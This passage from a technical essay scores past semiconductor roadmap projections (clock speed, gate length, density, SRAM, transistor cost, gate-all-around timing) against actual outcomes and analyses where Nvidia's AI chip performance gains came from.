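Yet the same tables allowed a high-performance chip only 251 watts in 2013, 1.7 times the 149 watts allowed in 2003. The projected chip would have drawn eight times its 2013 limit. Within that limit, it could have run at about 2.9 GHz, slightly slower than in 2003.

This calculation leaves out leakage, which would lower the estimated clock speed, and the many ways designers save power, which would raise it. The estimate is still much closer to the actual 4 GHz of 2013 than the published projection of 23 GHz. For the 2007 edition, which held power at just under 200 watts, the same calculation gives 3.6 GHz for 2013, compared with the committee's projection of 7.3 GHz.

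The committee knew that power was a problem. Kahng wrote in his slides that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016. He also named the remedy that the industry adopted a few years later, which was to put several cores on a chip and run each more slowly at a lower voltage. Lowering both the clock and the voltage of a core by 20% cuts its power to 0.8³ = 0.51 of what it was. Two such cores use about the same power as the original and can do 1.6 times the work, provided the program can be divided between them.

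The roadmap identified the obstacle and the way round it years ahead, yet still projected a clock speed of 19 or 23 GHz for 2013. It treated excess power as a gap for designers to close, not as a limit on clock speed. The 2007 edition reversed this. A note to its tables explains that the design group had slowed the projected growth in clock speed to reflect recent trends and to keep a chip within an affordable 200 watts. No improvement in the transistor would remove that cap, because it came from the cost of cooling and packaging.

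### A review for AI forecasting

In 2013 people trying to forecast AI became interested in this reversal. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the researcher Sebastian Nickel investigate how well the industry had foreseen the end of rising clock speeds. Nickel read the roadmap editions available online, compared their projections of clock frequency and voltage, and traced their explanations of the slowdown. He then wrote to people in the industry about what he could not explain.

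The timing puzzled him most, since engineers had long known about leakage. The 2001 roadmap listed three reasons why the clock could not keep doubling, and the next two editions listed four. The 2007 edition was the first to add the maximum power a chip could dissipate. One of the older reasons did involve heat, which affordable packaging could not remove fast enough from processors with very short steps, but the roadmap presented this as an argument against one design technique and not as a limit on the clock itself.

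Nickel asked his correspondents whether the 2007 revisions showed that earlier editions had failed to predict the breakdown, or only that the authors had set ambitious targets and kept them until failure was inevitable. Most who replied explained the physics. Only Robert Dennard, who devised the scaling rule, addressed the question. He said that he could not comment on wishful thinking versus hard facts, that predicting the future is difficult, and that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

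The review was small and paused before Nickel could pursue the question further, and a single reply is weak evidence of what hundreds of volunteers believed. Nickel was also partly wrong about voltage. He thought the voltage projections had become far more pessimistic in 2007, but for high-performance chips the large change came in the 2003 edition. The tables do support him on clock speed.

Dennard's reply suggests why experts who knew about the heat limit might leave it out of a projection. For thirty years, engineers had found ways past real obstacles, so anyone who lowered a projection because of a known problem had usually been wrong. A supplier that prepared too early lost only some money, but one that prepared for slow progress could lose its customers if progress stayed fast. It can therefore be sensible to plan for the higher number without believing it is more likely.

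### How far the "targets" defence holds

The committee never promised that the industry would reach these figures, and many of them were red entries, which it had warned about. Its target of 17% a year was a goal for researchers to attempt. The industry fell short, but that does not show the goal was a bad one, and the target may have made chips improve faster.

This defence works best for the distant years. Nobody in 2003 had a design for a 53 GHz processor, and readers had reason to treat the number as the continuation of a trend. The defence is weaker for the years soon after 2003, because the committee seems to have believed those figures. The 2003 edition says that companies used the central tables as targets to be "achieved ahead of schedule", and that competition therefore tended to make the roadmap obsolete quickly. The committee expected companies to beat its projections. They had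 done so for half-pitches in the 1990s, but gate lengths and clock speeds then fell behind the projections.

The committee was also slow to react. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reports that in July 2005, months after Intel's clock speeds had stopped rising, committee member Bob Doering of Texas Instruments called the coming edition "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures of scaling. He also spoke of growing difficulties in the same address. But that edition left the gate lengths unchanged and kept the projected 17% growth in clock speed.

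Wrong figures for the present or the past cannot be excused as targets. These included the 25-nanometre gate of 2007 and the dates at which memory chips had reached each half-pitch. In 2003, after manufacturers supplied stricter data that counted only products their customers had qualified, the committee moved the 250, 180 and 130 nanometre generations a year later, to 1998, 2000 and 2002. By the revised dates, the 1994 roadmap gave the correct year for 250 nanometres and dates one and two years too late for the next two generations, a smaller error than the older dates suggest. A forecast that starts from a published "current" value can therefore be wrong by a year or more from the outset.

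Outsiders read the roadmap as a prediction, as the foreword to the 2001 ITRS invited them to. For them, the difference between a target and a forecast is which way the number is likely to be wrong. The industry should usually fall short of an ambitious target, so a reader can discount it. But the roadmap's half-pitch projections in the 1990s were too cautious, while its gate-length and clock-speed projections in the 2000s were too bold, and readers could not tell from the tables when the errors had changed direction.

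## Whether it foresaw the end of shrinking

The last ITRS edition, for 2015, is best known for projecting that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021. SemiWiki compared its projected gate lengths with those in the 2013 edition and remarked on how much more pessimistic the committee had become. The projection concerned gate length, and gates have hardly shrunk since. It can look like another failure because chipmakers have kept fitting more transistors on each square millimetre.

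"The end of shrinking" can mean that gates stop getting shorter, that the number of transistors per unit of area stops rising, that memory cells stop getting smaller, or that the cost of each transistor stops falling. These need not happen together. A logic cell, the small block of transistors that carries out one basic operation, is a few gate pitches wide (the gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next) and several wire pitches tall. Designers can fit more transistors in the same area by reducing the cell's height, without shortening the gates. The denser chip may still cost more per transistor if the wafer has become expensive enough.

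### What the last two ITRS editions projected

The ITRS's 2013 device chapter still projected gates shorter than 10 nanometres for 2021 to 2028. Gates that short would have needed silicon channels less than 2 nanometres thick, or fewer than four repeating units of the crystal.

The same chapter of the 2013 edition gave a reason to doubt that anyone would want such gates, because it projected that ever shorter gates would bring almost no extra speed. The chapter supplemented the usual program, MASTAR, with quantum simulations from Purdue University. In the simulations, once the channel was shorter than 10 nanometres, many electrons tunnelled straight through the barrier between source and drain, which makes a transistor harder to turn off. To keep leakage constant, the designer has to raise the threshold voltage, and the drive current falls. The simulated current rose for only a few years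 and then dropped, a trend the chapter called "drastically different" from earlier projections. Intrinsic speed grew by 4% a year at first and then levelled off. Even if the 4% had lasted fifteen years, transistors would have become only 1.8 times as fast, compared with 6.3 times at the previous edition's 13% a year.

The committee's summary of that edition, the ITRS's *IRC Overview* (2013), expected shrinking in two dimensions to reach fundamental limits towards 2028. After that, more transistors per area would come from stacking them in layers. The overview also said that red numbers in the tables were "only meant as warnings", not targets, but that readers could reasonably use the other entries as a guide for forecasts. That concedes more than the 2001 edition did and makes it fair to score those entries.

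Two years later, the ITRS replaced the device chapter with one on logic and memory, *More Moore* (2015). The new chapter repeated the passage on gates below 10 nanometres almost word for word, with the dates moved to 2023–2030. Yet the edition's projected gate lengths, as SemiWiki reported them, stopped falling in 2021 at about 10 nanometres. SemiWiki attributed this to cost, since shorter gates were possible but too expensive to be worth making. The passage had evidently not been updated to match the projections, so the 2015 edition can be quoted in support of either continued shrinking or an end to it. The chapter also repeated the old sentence about starting with fully depleted SOI and moving on to multigate, four years after Intel had put FinFETs into production.

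### Gate length has nearly stopped falling

Gates had almost stopped shrinking before 2021, at a longer length than the committee had projected. Intel reported gates of 20 nanometres for its "14 nm" process of 2014 and 18 nanometres for its "10 nm" process of 2018. It was still using a refined version of the "10 nm" process for its newest processors in 2021. The schedule in the 2009 edition, which had replaced the over-ambitious one, held up well through 2014, for which it projected about 18 nanometres. For 2018 it projected 12, a third less than Intel's figure.

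Companies now seldom publish gate lengths, but they do publish gate pitches. Intel's show when the slowdown came:

| Intel process | Production | Gate pitch | Gate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "22 nm" | 2011 | 90 nm | 25–30 nm |
| "14 nm" | 2014 | 70 nm | 20 nm |
| "10 nm" | 2018 | 54 nm | 18 nm |
| Intel 4 | 2023 | 50 nm | – |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 50 nm | – |

The pitch fell by 40% in the seven years to 2018 and by 7% in the next seven.

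A rule of thumb explains why the gate got stuck. Working slides of the ITRS (2015), shown at a meeting at Stanford that July, set the gate of a FinFET at three times the width of the fin, and the gate of a gate-all-around transistor at twice the thickness of the channel. Below those ratios the drain's field reaches too far under the gate. For a channel 6 nanometres thick, this gives

FinFET: 3 × 6 = 18 nanometres

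gate-all-around: 2 × 6 = 12 nanometres.

The first result equals the gate length of Intel's "10 nm" process. The second equals the minimum in the IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), where gate length levels off at around 12 nanometres because shorter gates control the channel less well. A much thinner channel would allow a shorter gate, but thin silicon is hard to make uniformly and carries current poorly.

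Shortening the gate also does little now to make a transistor faster or smaller, though it did both in the 1990s. The IRDS expected the gate pitch to stop shrinking at 38 nanometres, with about 14 of those reserved for the metal contact between neighbouring gates. A 12-nanometre gate would leave 12 nanometres for insulation, or 6 on each side of the gate. If engineers shortened the gate to 10 nanometres and changed nothing else, the pitch would fall to 36, a reduction of 5%.

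The 2015 edition correctly predicted that gates would stop shrinking within a few years, after four editions in a row had projected 13 nanometres for 2013. But the length at which it expected them to stop was wrong by nearly a factor of two at Intel. The 12-nanometre floor is still untested because gates in production are well above that length. Gates below 10 nanometres are still at the research stage. Intel (2023) presented them as a possible use for channels made of materials only a few atoms thick, and showed prototypes.

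### Transistors per area are still increasing, more slowly

Intel's latest process, 18A, shows how density can rise without smaller gates or a tighter pitch. The densest logic cells are 160 nanometres tall, down from 210 in the Intel 3 process, partly because Intel moved the power wires to the back of the wafer. The gate pitch is 50 nanometres in both processes. The shorter cell alone gives 210/160 = 1.31 times as many cells per area, in line with the 30% density gain Intel advertises.

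Another method, which the IRDS calls "fin depopulation", is to use fewer, taller fins in each transistor, so that the cell needs less height for the same current. Engineers can also place contacts directly above the working part of a transistor and reduce the gaps between neighbouring cells. Each of these steps works only a few times; for example, a transistor with three fins can go down to two and then one.

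The next table shows how much such methods increased density at TSMC, according to the company's own figures. The "16 nm" row is the starting point.

| TSMC process | Volume production | Density compared with the row above | Smallest SRAM cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16 nm" | 2015 | – | 0.070 µm² |
| N7 | 2018 | 3.3× | 0.027 µm² |
| N5 | 2020 | 1.8× | 0.021 µm² |
| N3E | 2023 | 1.6× | 0.021 µm² |
| N2 | 2025 | 1.15× | about 0.019 µm² |

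The figure of 1.15 is for a chip that mixes logic with memory and analogue circuits, while the earlier figures are for logic alone. Logic density rose 9.5-fold from 2015 to 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. In 2015 the ITRS set a target of halving chip area every two to three years. TSMC met that target for logic for eight years, but N2 fell far short of it.

Transistor density rose less for whole chips than for their logic. Apple's A12 phone processor of 2018, made on N7, has 6.9 billion transistors on 83 square millimetres. The A17 Pro of 2023, made on TSMC's first "3 nm" process, has 19 billion on 104 square millimetres. Density rose from 83 million to 183 million transistors per square millimetre in five years, a rate of doubling every 4.4 years.

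By 2020 the roadmap's writers had scaled back their targets. They had also started to publish a forecast alongside them, which the ITRS had rarely done:

| Gain in each generation | Target, 2015 | Target, 2020 | Forecast, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | over 30% | over 15% | 6% until 2025 |
| Reduction in energy per switch | over 50% | over 30% | 11% |
| Reduction in chip area | over 50% | over 30% | 20% until 2025 |

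The forecast that chips would shrink by 20% in each of the two generations between 2020 and 2025 implied that density would rise by a factor of 1/0.8² = 1.56. For a mixed chip, TSMC gives a gain of 1.3 from N5 to N3E and 1.15 from N3E to N2, or 1.50 in total, so the forecast was 4% too high. It covered only five years, and TSMC had probably settled much of its plan for "3 nm" when the forecast was made. Still, it is one of the best numerical projections in the series, and it came from a table that listed expected values separately from the industry's targets. The target in the same document, a 30% reduction per generation, would have implied a factor of 2.04.

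The rest of the forecast is more doubtful. The IRDS forecast that chip area would shrink by an average of 28% per generation over the six generations from 2020 to 2034. If area shrinks by 20% in each of the first two steps, it has to shrink by about 33% in each of the last three. The roadmap therefore projected that density would improve faster after 2025 than before, with the extra gains coming from stacking.

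The expected dates for stacking have moved later. In the slides of July 2015, circuits were to be built in layers on one wafer from 2024 onwards. In the 2020 edition, stacked pairs of transistors were due in 2028 and full layers of circuits after 2031, when there would be no room left to shrink in two dimensions. Imec now expects the pairs in the early 2030s. At a conference in December 2023, Intel showed stacked pairs with a gate pitch of 60 nanometres, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Demonstrates Breakthroughs in Next-Generation Transistor Scaling for Future Nodes* (2023). That pitch is wider than the 50 nanometres Intel already had in production, so two layers would give at most 2 × 50/60 = 1.67 times the density of one ordinary layer.

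Heat limits the value of the extra transistors. In the 2020 forecast, density rises by a factor of 5.2 over the five steps to 2034, but the energy of each switching event falls only to 0.56 of its starting value. At the same clock speed, a square millimetre would therefore give off 5.2 × 0.56 = 2.9 times as much heat. Keeping the heat constant would require cutting the clock speed from 3.1 GHz to about 1.1 GHz. The IRDS's own, more detailed calculation gave 0.8 GHz. Even without the heat limit, it projected a lower clock speed for 2034 (2.9 GHz) than for 2025 (3.5 GHz), because the resistance of ever thinner copper wires cancels out the gains from better transistors.

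### Memory cells stopped first

SRAM, the memory that sits on the same chip as the logic, stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. The cell shrank by a factor of 2.6 between TSMC's "16 nm" process and N7, and by 1.3 between N7 and N5. The first version of TSMC's "3 nm" process had a cell 5% smaller than N5's, but N3E, the version most customers use, returned to N5's 0.021 square micrometres. For N2, TSMC reported memory arrays with about a tenth more bits per area, so SRAM density rose about as much in five years as it used to in a few months. The table's last figure assumes that the whole gain in N2 came from a smaller cell.

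SRAM scaling stalled before logic scaling because the densest SRAM cells already used a single fin for each transistor, leaving designers none to remove. They could shrink these cells further only by packing fins and gates closer together, and both pitches had nearly stopped falling.

The effect on a whole chip is large. TSMC's example of a mixed chip is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. If the logic becomes 1.6 times as dense and the rest stays the same, the area shrinks to

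0.5/1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.81

of what it was, a gain in density of only 1.23. Even infinitely dense logic could do no more than halve the area of such a chip. This is the arithmetic of Amdahl's law again, applied to space instead of time.

The ITRS did not predict that SRAM would shrink more slowly. Its 2013 and 2015 editions warned that small SRAM cells might not hold data reliably, because random differences between transistors and electrical noise affect small cells more. They listed replacing the six-transistor cell as a long-term goal, mainly because it takes up so much space. By 2020, the IRDS listed the SRAM slowdown among the challenges for the years up to 2025 and correctly attributed it to the slower shrinking of fin and gate pitch. This forecast was correct but late, because TSMC's N5 was entering production that year with an SRAM cell only a fifth smaller than N7's.

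Flash memory cells stopped shrinking when makers moved to stacked layers, but capacity kept growing because makers could add more layers. The roadmap underestimated how many they could add. In 2020 the IRDS described chips with 96 layers as in volume production, 128 as achievable, and 192 and 256 as "possible". SK Hynix began mass production of a chip with 321 layers in late 2024.

DRAM lies between the two. Its makers still shrink the flat cell in small steps. The IRDS expected them to switch to stacking once further shrinking was no longer economical, but it gave no year. Flash shows that capacity can keep growing on trend after shrinking in a plane ends, if stacking is cheap. Stacking flash is cheap because makers form the cells in many layers at once. Nobody has found an equally cheap way to stack SRAM or logic, where every layer needs its own careful patterning.

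### Whether transistors still get cheaper

If yields stay the same, the cost of a chip is proportional to the price of a wafer times the area of the chip. In 2015 the ITRS allowed wafers to become up to 25% more expensive with each generation while the area of a chip halved. At that limit, a chip would cost 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 times as much as before, a saving of 37.5%, which is within the ITRS target of 35 to 40%.

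The targets of 2020 are less consistent. Wafers could now cost up to 30% more, chips were to shrink by at least 30%, and the same chip was to become 15% cheaper. But if wafers cost 30% more and chips shrink by 30%, each chip is only 9% cheaper (1.30 × 0.70 = 0.91). To save 15%, manufacturers would have to limit the rise in wafer cost to 21% or shrink chips by more than 30%. The same document forecast a 20% reduction in area, which would make the chip 4% more expensive if wafers cost 30% more. The IRDS did not state this, but readers who combined its area forecast with its allowance for wafer costs could have concluded that transistors might stop getting cheaper.

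Patterning is the main reason wafers became so expensive. Older lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which cannot print lines at a half-pitch of 22 nanometres in a single exposure. Manufacturers have to split the pattern across two or more exposures, and the ITRS estimated in 2013 that this would almost double the cost of lithography. Machines using extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometres, need fewer exposures, but they arrived years late and are also very expensive.

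The evidence on actual costs conflicts, largely because companies keep their costs secret. In the mid-2010s Intel published charts showing its cost per transistor still falling through the "14 nm" and "10 nm" generations. At a conference in December 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented an estimate that the cost of 100 million logic gates had not fallen since the "28 nm" generation of about 2012. These claims can both be right, because Intel was describing its own manufacturing costs, partly as a projection, and a customer like Google also pays the foundry's profit.

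A mixed chip gains 15% in density on N2, so its transistors get cheaper only if the wafer's price rises by less than 15%. Press reports have put N2 wafers 10% to 50% above those for TSMC's "3 nm" processes. A 10% rise would make transistors slightly cheaper, while a 50% rise would make them about 30% more expensive.

Economists disagree even about the preceding years. Flamm, whose earlier work connected the roadmap with faster price declines, later found that the fall in quality-adjusted processor prices had slowed sharply. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel objected that Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older models, so standard indexes missed most of the improvement. By comparing the performance of new models at launch, they estimated that prices fell about 42% a year between 2009 and 2013. Both sides measured what buyers got for their money, which includes better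 chip design, so their results cannot show whether each transistor became cheaper to make. The disputed period also ends before the steepest rise in wafer prices.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis, reporting on the main transistor conference in December 2025, wrote that improvements in scaling, power and chip cost had "slowed to a crawl". They added that people who bet against the industry have usually looked foolish. For customers of the leading foundries, the cost of a transistor has been roughly flat for several generations. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether it is still falling slightly or has begun to rise.

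### Gate-all-around as a second test

The move from FinFETs to gate-all-around transistors allows a repeat of the test in the section on FinFET dates. By then, the committee had already forecast one such transition incorrectly and could have learned from it.

In 2013 the ITRS listed gate-all-around transistors among the challenges for 2013 to 2020 but gave no specific year for them. It expressed regret that there had not been time to simulate the device. The July 2015 slides showed FinFETs lasting until 2019 and gate-all-around starting in 2018. HPCwire reported that the final edition anticipated the change around 2019, but the chapter's text said that FinFETs would last until the end of 2020 and that gate-all-around would be needed after that. By 2020 the IRDS expected FinFETs to last until 2025 and the transition to begin "beyond 2022".

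Samsung started making gate-all-around transistors in June 2022, in its "3 nm" process, at first in small volumes. Intel followed in late 2025 with its 18A process, which it uses for the Panther Lake laptop processors that went on sale in January 2026. TSMC began volume production of its own gate-all-around process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, however, still use FinFETs.

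In the table below, "beyond 2020" counts as 2021 and "beyond 2022" as 2023.

| Projection | Start of gate-all-around | Against Samsung, 2022 | Against the second company, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides, July 2015 | 2018 | 4 years early | 7 years early |
| 2015 edition, as HPCwire reported it | 2019 | 3 years early | 6 years early |
| 2015 edition, text | 2021 | 1 year early | 4 years early |
| 2020 edition | 2023 | 1 year late | 2 years early |

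The ITRS predicted gate-all-around transistors no better than it had predicted FinFETs. Its 2003 edition forecast the FinFET seven years ahead, and the date was one year too early for the first company to adopt it and five years too early for the second. Its gate-all-around projections, made only three to six years ahead, missed by similar or larger amounts. The 2020 edition did better, with a range from "beyond 2022" to 2025 that covers the dates when Samsung and TSMC adopted the design. But that forecast was made only a few years ahead, after Samsung had announced its plans. The group that wrote it also included engineers from Samsung and TSMC, though its membership list has nobody from Intel.

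The error arose because the committee again expected gates to shrink too fast. According to the 2015 chapter, companies would need gate-all-around transistors once fins could not get any narrower and gates could therefore not get any shorter. But gates stayed near 18 nanometres, so fins remained good enough for longer. TSMC could build its entire "3 nm" generation with a transistor it already knew how to make, avoiding the risk of a new device.

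Gate length was only part of the reason when manufacturers replaced fins with nanosheets. Designers had been removing fins to shrink their cells, and each fin removed cut a transistor's current by a large step. With nanosheets, designers can choose the width that suits the circuit, and several sheets stacked under one gate carry more current than a single fin in the same space. Manufacturers also control a nanosheet's thickness by growing it as a layer, which is more precise than etching a fin.

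The second company followed the first more than three years later, almost the same gap as with the FinFET, so any single projected year was bound to be wrong for part of the industry.

The committee was right again that gate-all-around transistors with flat-lying channels would follow FinFETs, but it was less accurate about the details. The 2013 and 2015 editions described the channels as nanowires, which are easiest for a gate to control but carry little current. Companies chose wide, flat sheets, which the IRDS named in 2020. The July 2015 slides also showed upright gate-all-around transistors arriving between 2022 and 2028. By late 2026, no company had used one in a leading logic process.

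## Where the gains in AI chips come from

In August 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, presented a slide explaining how the company's chips had become about a thousand times faster at running neural networks in roughly ten years. He credited a factor of only 2.5 to better manufacturing, the part the ITRS tried to project. If Dally is right, the roadmap's errors concern a small part of the progress in AI hardware. The specifications of Nvidia's chips suggest that manufacturing accounts for more of the progress, between a quarter and a third.

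### Dally's thousandfold gain

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) covers chips from the K20X of 2012, which could do 3.94 trillion operations a second, to the H100, which could do 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, which could do 20,000 trillion.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
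| Process technology | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Because the factors multiply, their shares of the total gain G have to be compared by logarithms, with a factor f contributing ln f / ln G. For the H100, number formats contribute 40%, complex instructions 37%, process technology 13% and sparsity 10%. StatNano (2023) quotes Dally's summary: "By and large, the biggest gain we got was from better number representation."

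Nvidia sells these chips, and the figures are peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. The choice of starting point also exaggerates the gain. Nvidia built the K20X for scientific computing, and its figure counts 32-bit operations, while the B200's counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half of them. Without this sparsity assumption, the gain falls from 1,000-fold to 500-fold.

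Dally's slides credit process technology with a factor of 2.5, but the H100 has nearly eight times as many transistors per square millimetre as the K20X (about 80 billion in total, against 7.1 billion). The slides don't explain how the 2.5 was derived, but it cannot be a count of transistors. The circuits behind the "complex instructions" are built from the extra transistors, so part of the factor of 12.5 for those instructions also depended on shrinking. Crediting manufacturing with the whole gain in density would raise its share from 13% to 30%. Either share is defensible, since the gain needed both the extra transistors and a good use for them.

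### From the A100 to Rubin

Comparing two more recent chips avoids the problem of the K20X, because Nvidia designed both with neural networks in mind. The A100 came out in 2020, on TSMC's "7 nm" process. Rubin, three generations later, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The speeds for Rubin below are Nvidia's published figures. Its transistor count, clock speed and power come from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Each of its two dies (pieces of silicon) is assumed to have an area of about 800 square millimetres, as they are close to the largest size a lithography machine can expose.

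| | A100 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 826 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 1.9 |
| Transistors | 54.2 billion | 336 billion | 6.2 |
| Transistors per mm² | 66 million | 210 million | 3.2 |
| Clock | 1.41 GHz | 2.38 GHz | 1.7 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion per second) | 312 | 4,000 | 12.8 |
| Peak speed, 4-bit (trillion per second) | 1,248 | 35,000 | 28 |
| Power | 400 W | up to 2,300 W | 5.8 |
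| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.56 | 19.2 | 12.3 |

All speeds exclude sparsity. In 2020 most AI developers used 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia now expects them to use 4-bit ones, so the headline gain is from 312 to 35,000, a factor of 112. The next table breaks down this gain and the gain with 16-bit numbers on both chips.

| Source of gain | 16-bit to 4-bit | Share | 16-bit on both | Share |
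|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 4.0× | 29% | – | – |
| Silicon area | 1.9× | 14% | 1.9× | 26% |
| Transistor density | 3.2× | 25% | 3.2× | 46% |
| Clock | 1.7× | 11% | 1.7× | 21% |
| Remainder | 2.7× | 21% | 1.2× | 8% |
| Total | 112× | | 12.8× | |

The remainder in the first column mostly reflects a decision about what to put on the chip. By Chu and colleagues' account, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor, Blackwell, at 4 bits because Nvidia increased the number of processor blocks from 160 to 224, raised the clock by 25% and doubled the width of the units that multiply matrices:

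224/160 × 1.25 × 2 = 3.5.

Nvidia doubled the width only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin is just 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell. If the remainder also counts as a gain from number formats, then number formats account for nearly half of the 112, which is close to Dally's estimate.

Transistor density accounts for a quarter of the headline gain, and density and clock speed together account for 36%. The roadmap projected both, although Nvidia achieved the higher clock speed partly by using more power. With the number format held fixed, the two account for two-thirds of the gain. The density figure may be slightly too high, because Rubin's transistor count may include its small extra dies for input and output.

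The choice of number format can reverse the result. Glenn K. Lockwood lists Rubin at 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, while the older A100 performed 624 trillion. Nvidia has moved its customers to 8-bit floating-point numbers and now devotes very little hardware to 8-bit integers. A forecast of "FLOP/s" that does not name a format can therefore be right for one format and wrong by a factor of nearly ten for another on the same chip.

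### Per watt and per dollar

Rubin's extra speed takes a lot of electricity. At 2,300 watts, its gain per watt over the A100 is about 20-fold when the format changes from 16 to 4 bits, but only 2.2-fold when both chips use 16 bits. The 16-bit gain amounts to a doubling about every five years. At Rubin's 1,800-watt setting, the 16-bit gain would be 2.8-fold if the chip lost no speed, so the true figure is somewhat lower.

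Nvidia does not publish a price for Rubin, and *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) notes that AMD gives no price per chip either. AMD released its comparable accelerator, the MI455X, in July 2026 and sells it in racks of 72 called Helios. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, or about $69,000 to $76,000 per accelerator, including its share of the rack's processors and networking. Nvidia launched its A100 server at $199,000 for eight chips, or about $25,000 each on the same basis.

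The price per accelerator therefore roughly tripled. According to AMD, the MI455X peaks at 5,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 16 times the A100's speed, and at 40,300 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Without adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar rose a little over fivefold if both chips use 16-bit numbers, and 42- to 46-fold if the MI455X uses 4-bit numbers instead. These estimates are rough because they compare two companies' systems and one of the prices comes from a press report, but the gap between the two gains is far too large for more accurate prices to close.

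Part of the gain per chip disappears in comparisons per dollar or per watt, because a package with twice the silicon costs more and draws more power. Nearly doubling the area therefore increased Rubin's specified performance much more than the performance available on a fixed budget.

### Number formats

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes n² single-digit multiplications, and a multiplier circuit grows in much the same way. In Dally's figures for a "45 nm" process, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and two 8-bit integers 0.2, close to the expected ratio of 16. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move faster between chips.

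Neural networks tolerate numbers with few bits because each result sums thousands of products, and small errors largely cancel. At 4 bits, though, the errors can be large, because only 16 values are available. If those are whole numbers, 1.5 has to become 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Spacing the values more closely near zero reduces the worst case to 13% for a 4-bit floating-point format, or 9% for a logarithmic one that Dally favours. Designers also give each small group of numbers a shared scale factor, so that the 16 values cover only that group's range.

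The scale factor itself takes up space. With 8 bits of scale for every 16 numbers, each number costs

4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits.

Going from 4 to 2 bits would reduce this to 2.5, a saving of 1.8 times instead of 2, and would leave each number only four possible values. Some language models go lower, such as Microsoft's BitNet b1.58, whose stored weights take only three values, but the numbers passing between its layers still have 8 bits. The number of bits can perhaps be halved once more, at best.

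### Matrix instructions and sparsity

A chip uses energy on every instruction before it does any arithmetic, because it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and collect its inputs. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so a chip that does one at a time uses 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. To reduce this imbalance, Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices at once. In its 8-bit version, the arithmetic takes 160 picojoules, and Dally gives the overhead as 16%.

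For each unit of energy used for useful arithmetic, the chip's total energy use fell from 21 units to 1.16, an 18-fold improvement. Removing all the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by only another factor of 1.16. Of all the sources of gains in Dally's account, this is the one that engineers have most clearly used up.

Sparsity has delivered less than its nominal twofold speedup. Starting with the A100, Nvidia's chips could run twice as fast if two of every four weights in a network were zero. Forcing half of the weights to zero made models less accurate, and Chu and colleagues write that programmers "basically ignored" the feature. AMD removed it for several number formats on the predecessor to the MI455X to save space on the chip.

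Rubin has a new version that detects zeros while the model is running. With it, Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion operations a second instead of 35,000. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that most models need no changes, and company tests in which accuracy held up. Chu and colleagues found many engineers still sceptical. Even if it works fully, the gain is a factor of 1.4.

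### Packages, power and cooling

The A100 was already about as large as a single die can be. To make a larger chip, Nvidia joined two dies in one package with a link fast enough for software to treat them as one chip. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) describes a chip built from eight compute dies on top of two larger ones. Splitting a chip into several dies also reduces the waste from defects, because the manufacturer can discard one bad die before assembly.

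Packages can keep growing, but they become harder to build. A large package warps as it heats up, and Rubin needed a stiffening frame that Blackwell did without. The heat is a bigger problem. Dividing each chip's power by its silicon area gives

A100: 400/826 = 0.5 watts per square millimetre

Rubin: 2,300/1,600 = 1.4 watts per square millimetre.

Some of that power goes to the memory beside the dies, but the threefold rise is to be expected now that Dennard scaling no longer holds. Nvidia copes by cooling Rubin with liquid, a one-time switch that postpones the heat limit that stopped processor clock speeds from rising in the mid-2000s.

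Nvidia also raised Rubin's power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to stay ahead of AMD, Tom's Hardware reported before the launch. Chu and colleagues note that the higher setting increases a rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less. Customers often cannot use the higher setting anyway, because the electricity supply to their data centre is fixed, so the relevant gains for them are in performance per watt. Nvidia has started to quote specifications for a whole 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which allows 2,500 watts for each chip and its supporting equipment.

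### Memory bandwidth

A chip's speed depends partly on how quickly its memory supplies numbers. Between the A100 and Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 12.3-fold, almost exactly as much as 16-bit speed, but it didn't keep up with the gain from switching to 4-bit arithmetic. A 4-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so Rubin's memory can deliver about 49 times as many numbers a second as the A100's, while its 4-bit arithmetic is 112 times as fast as the A100's 16-bit arithmetic.

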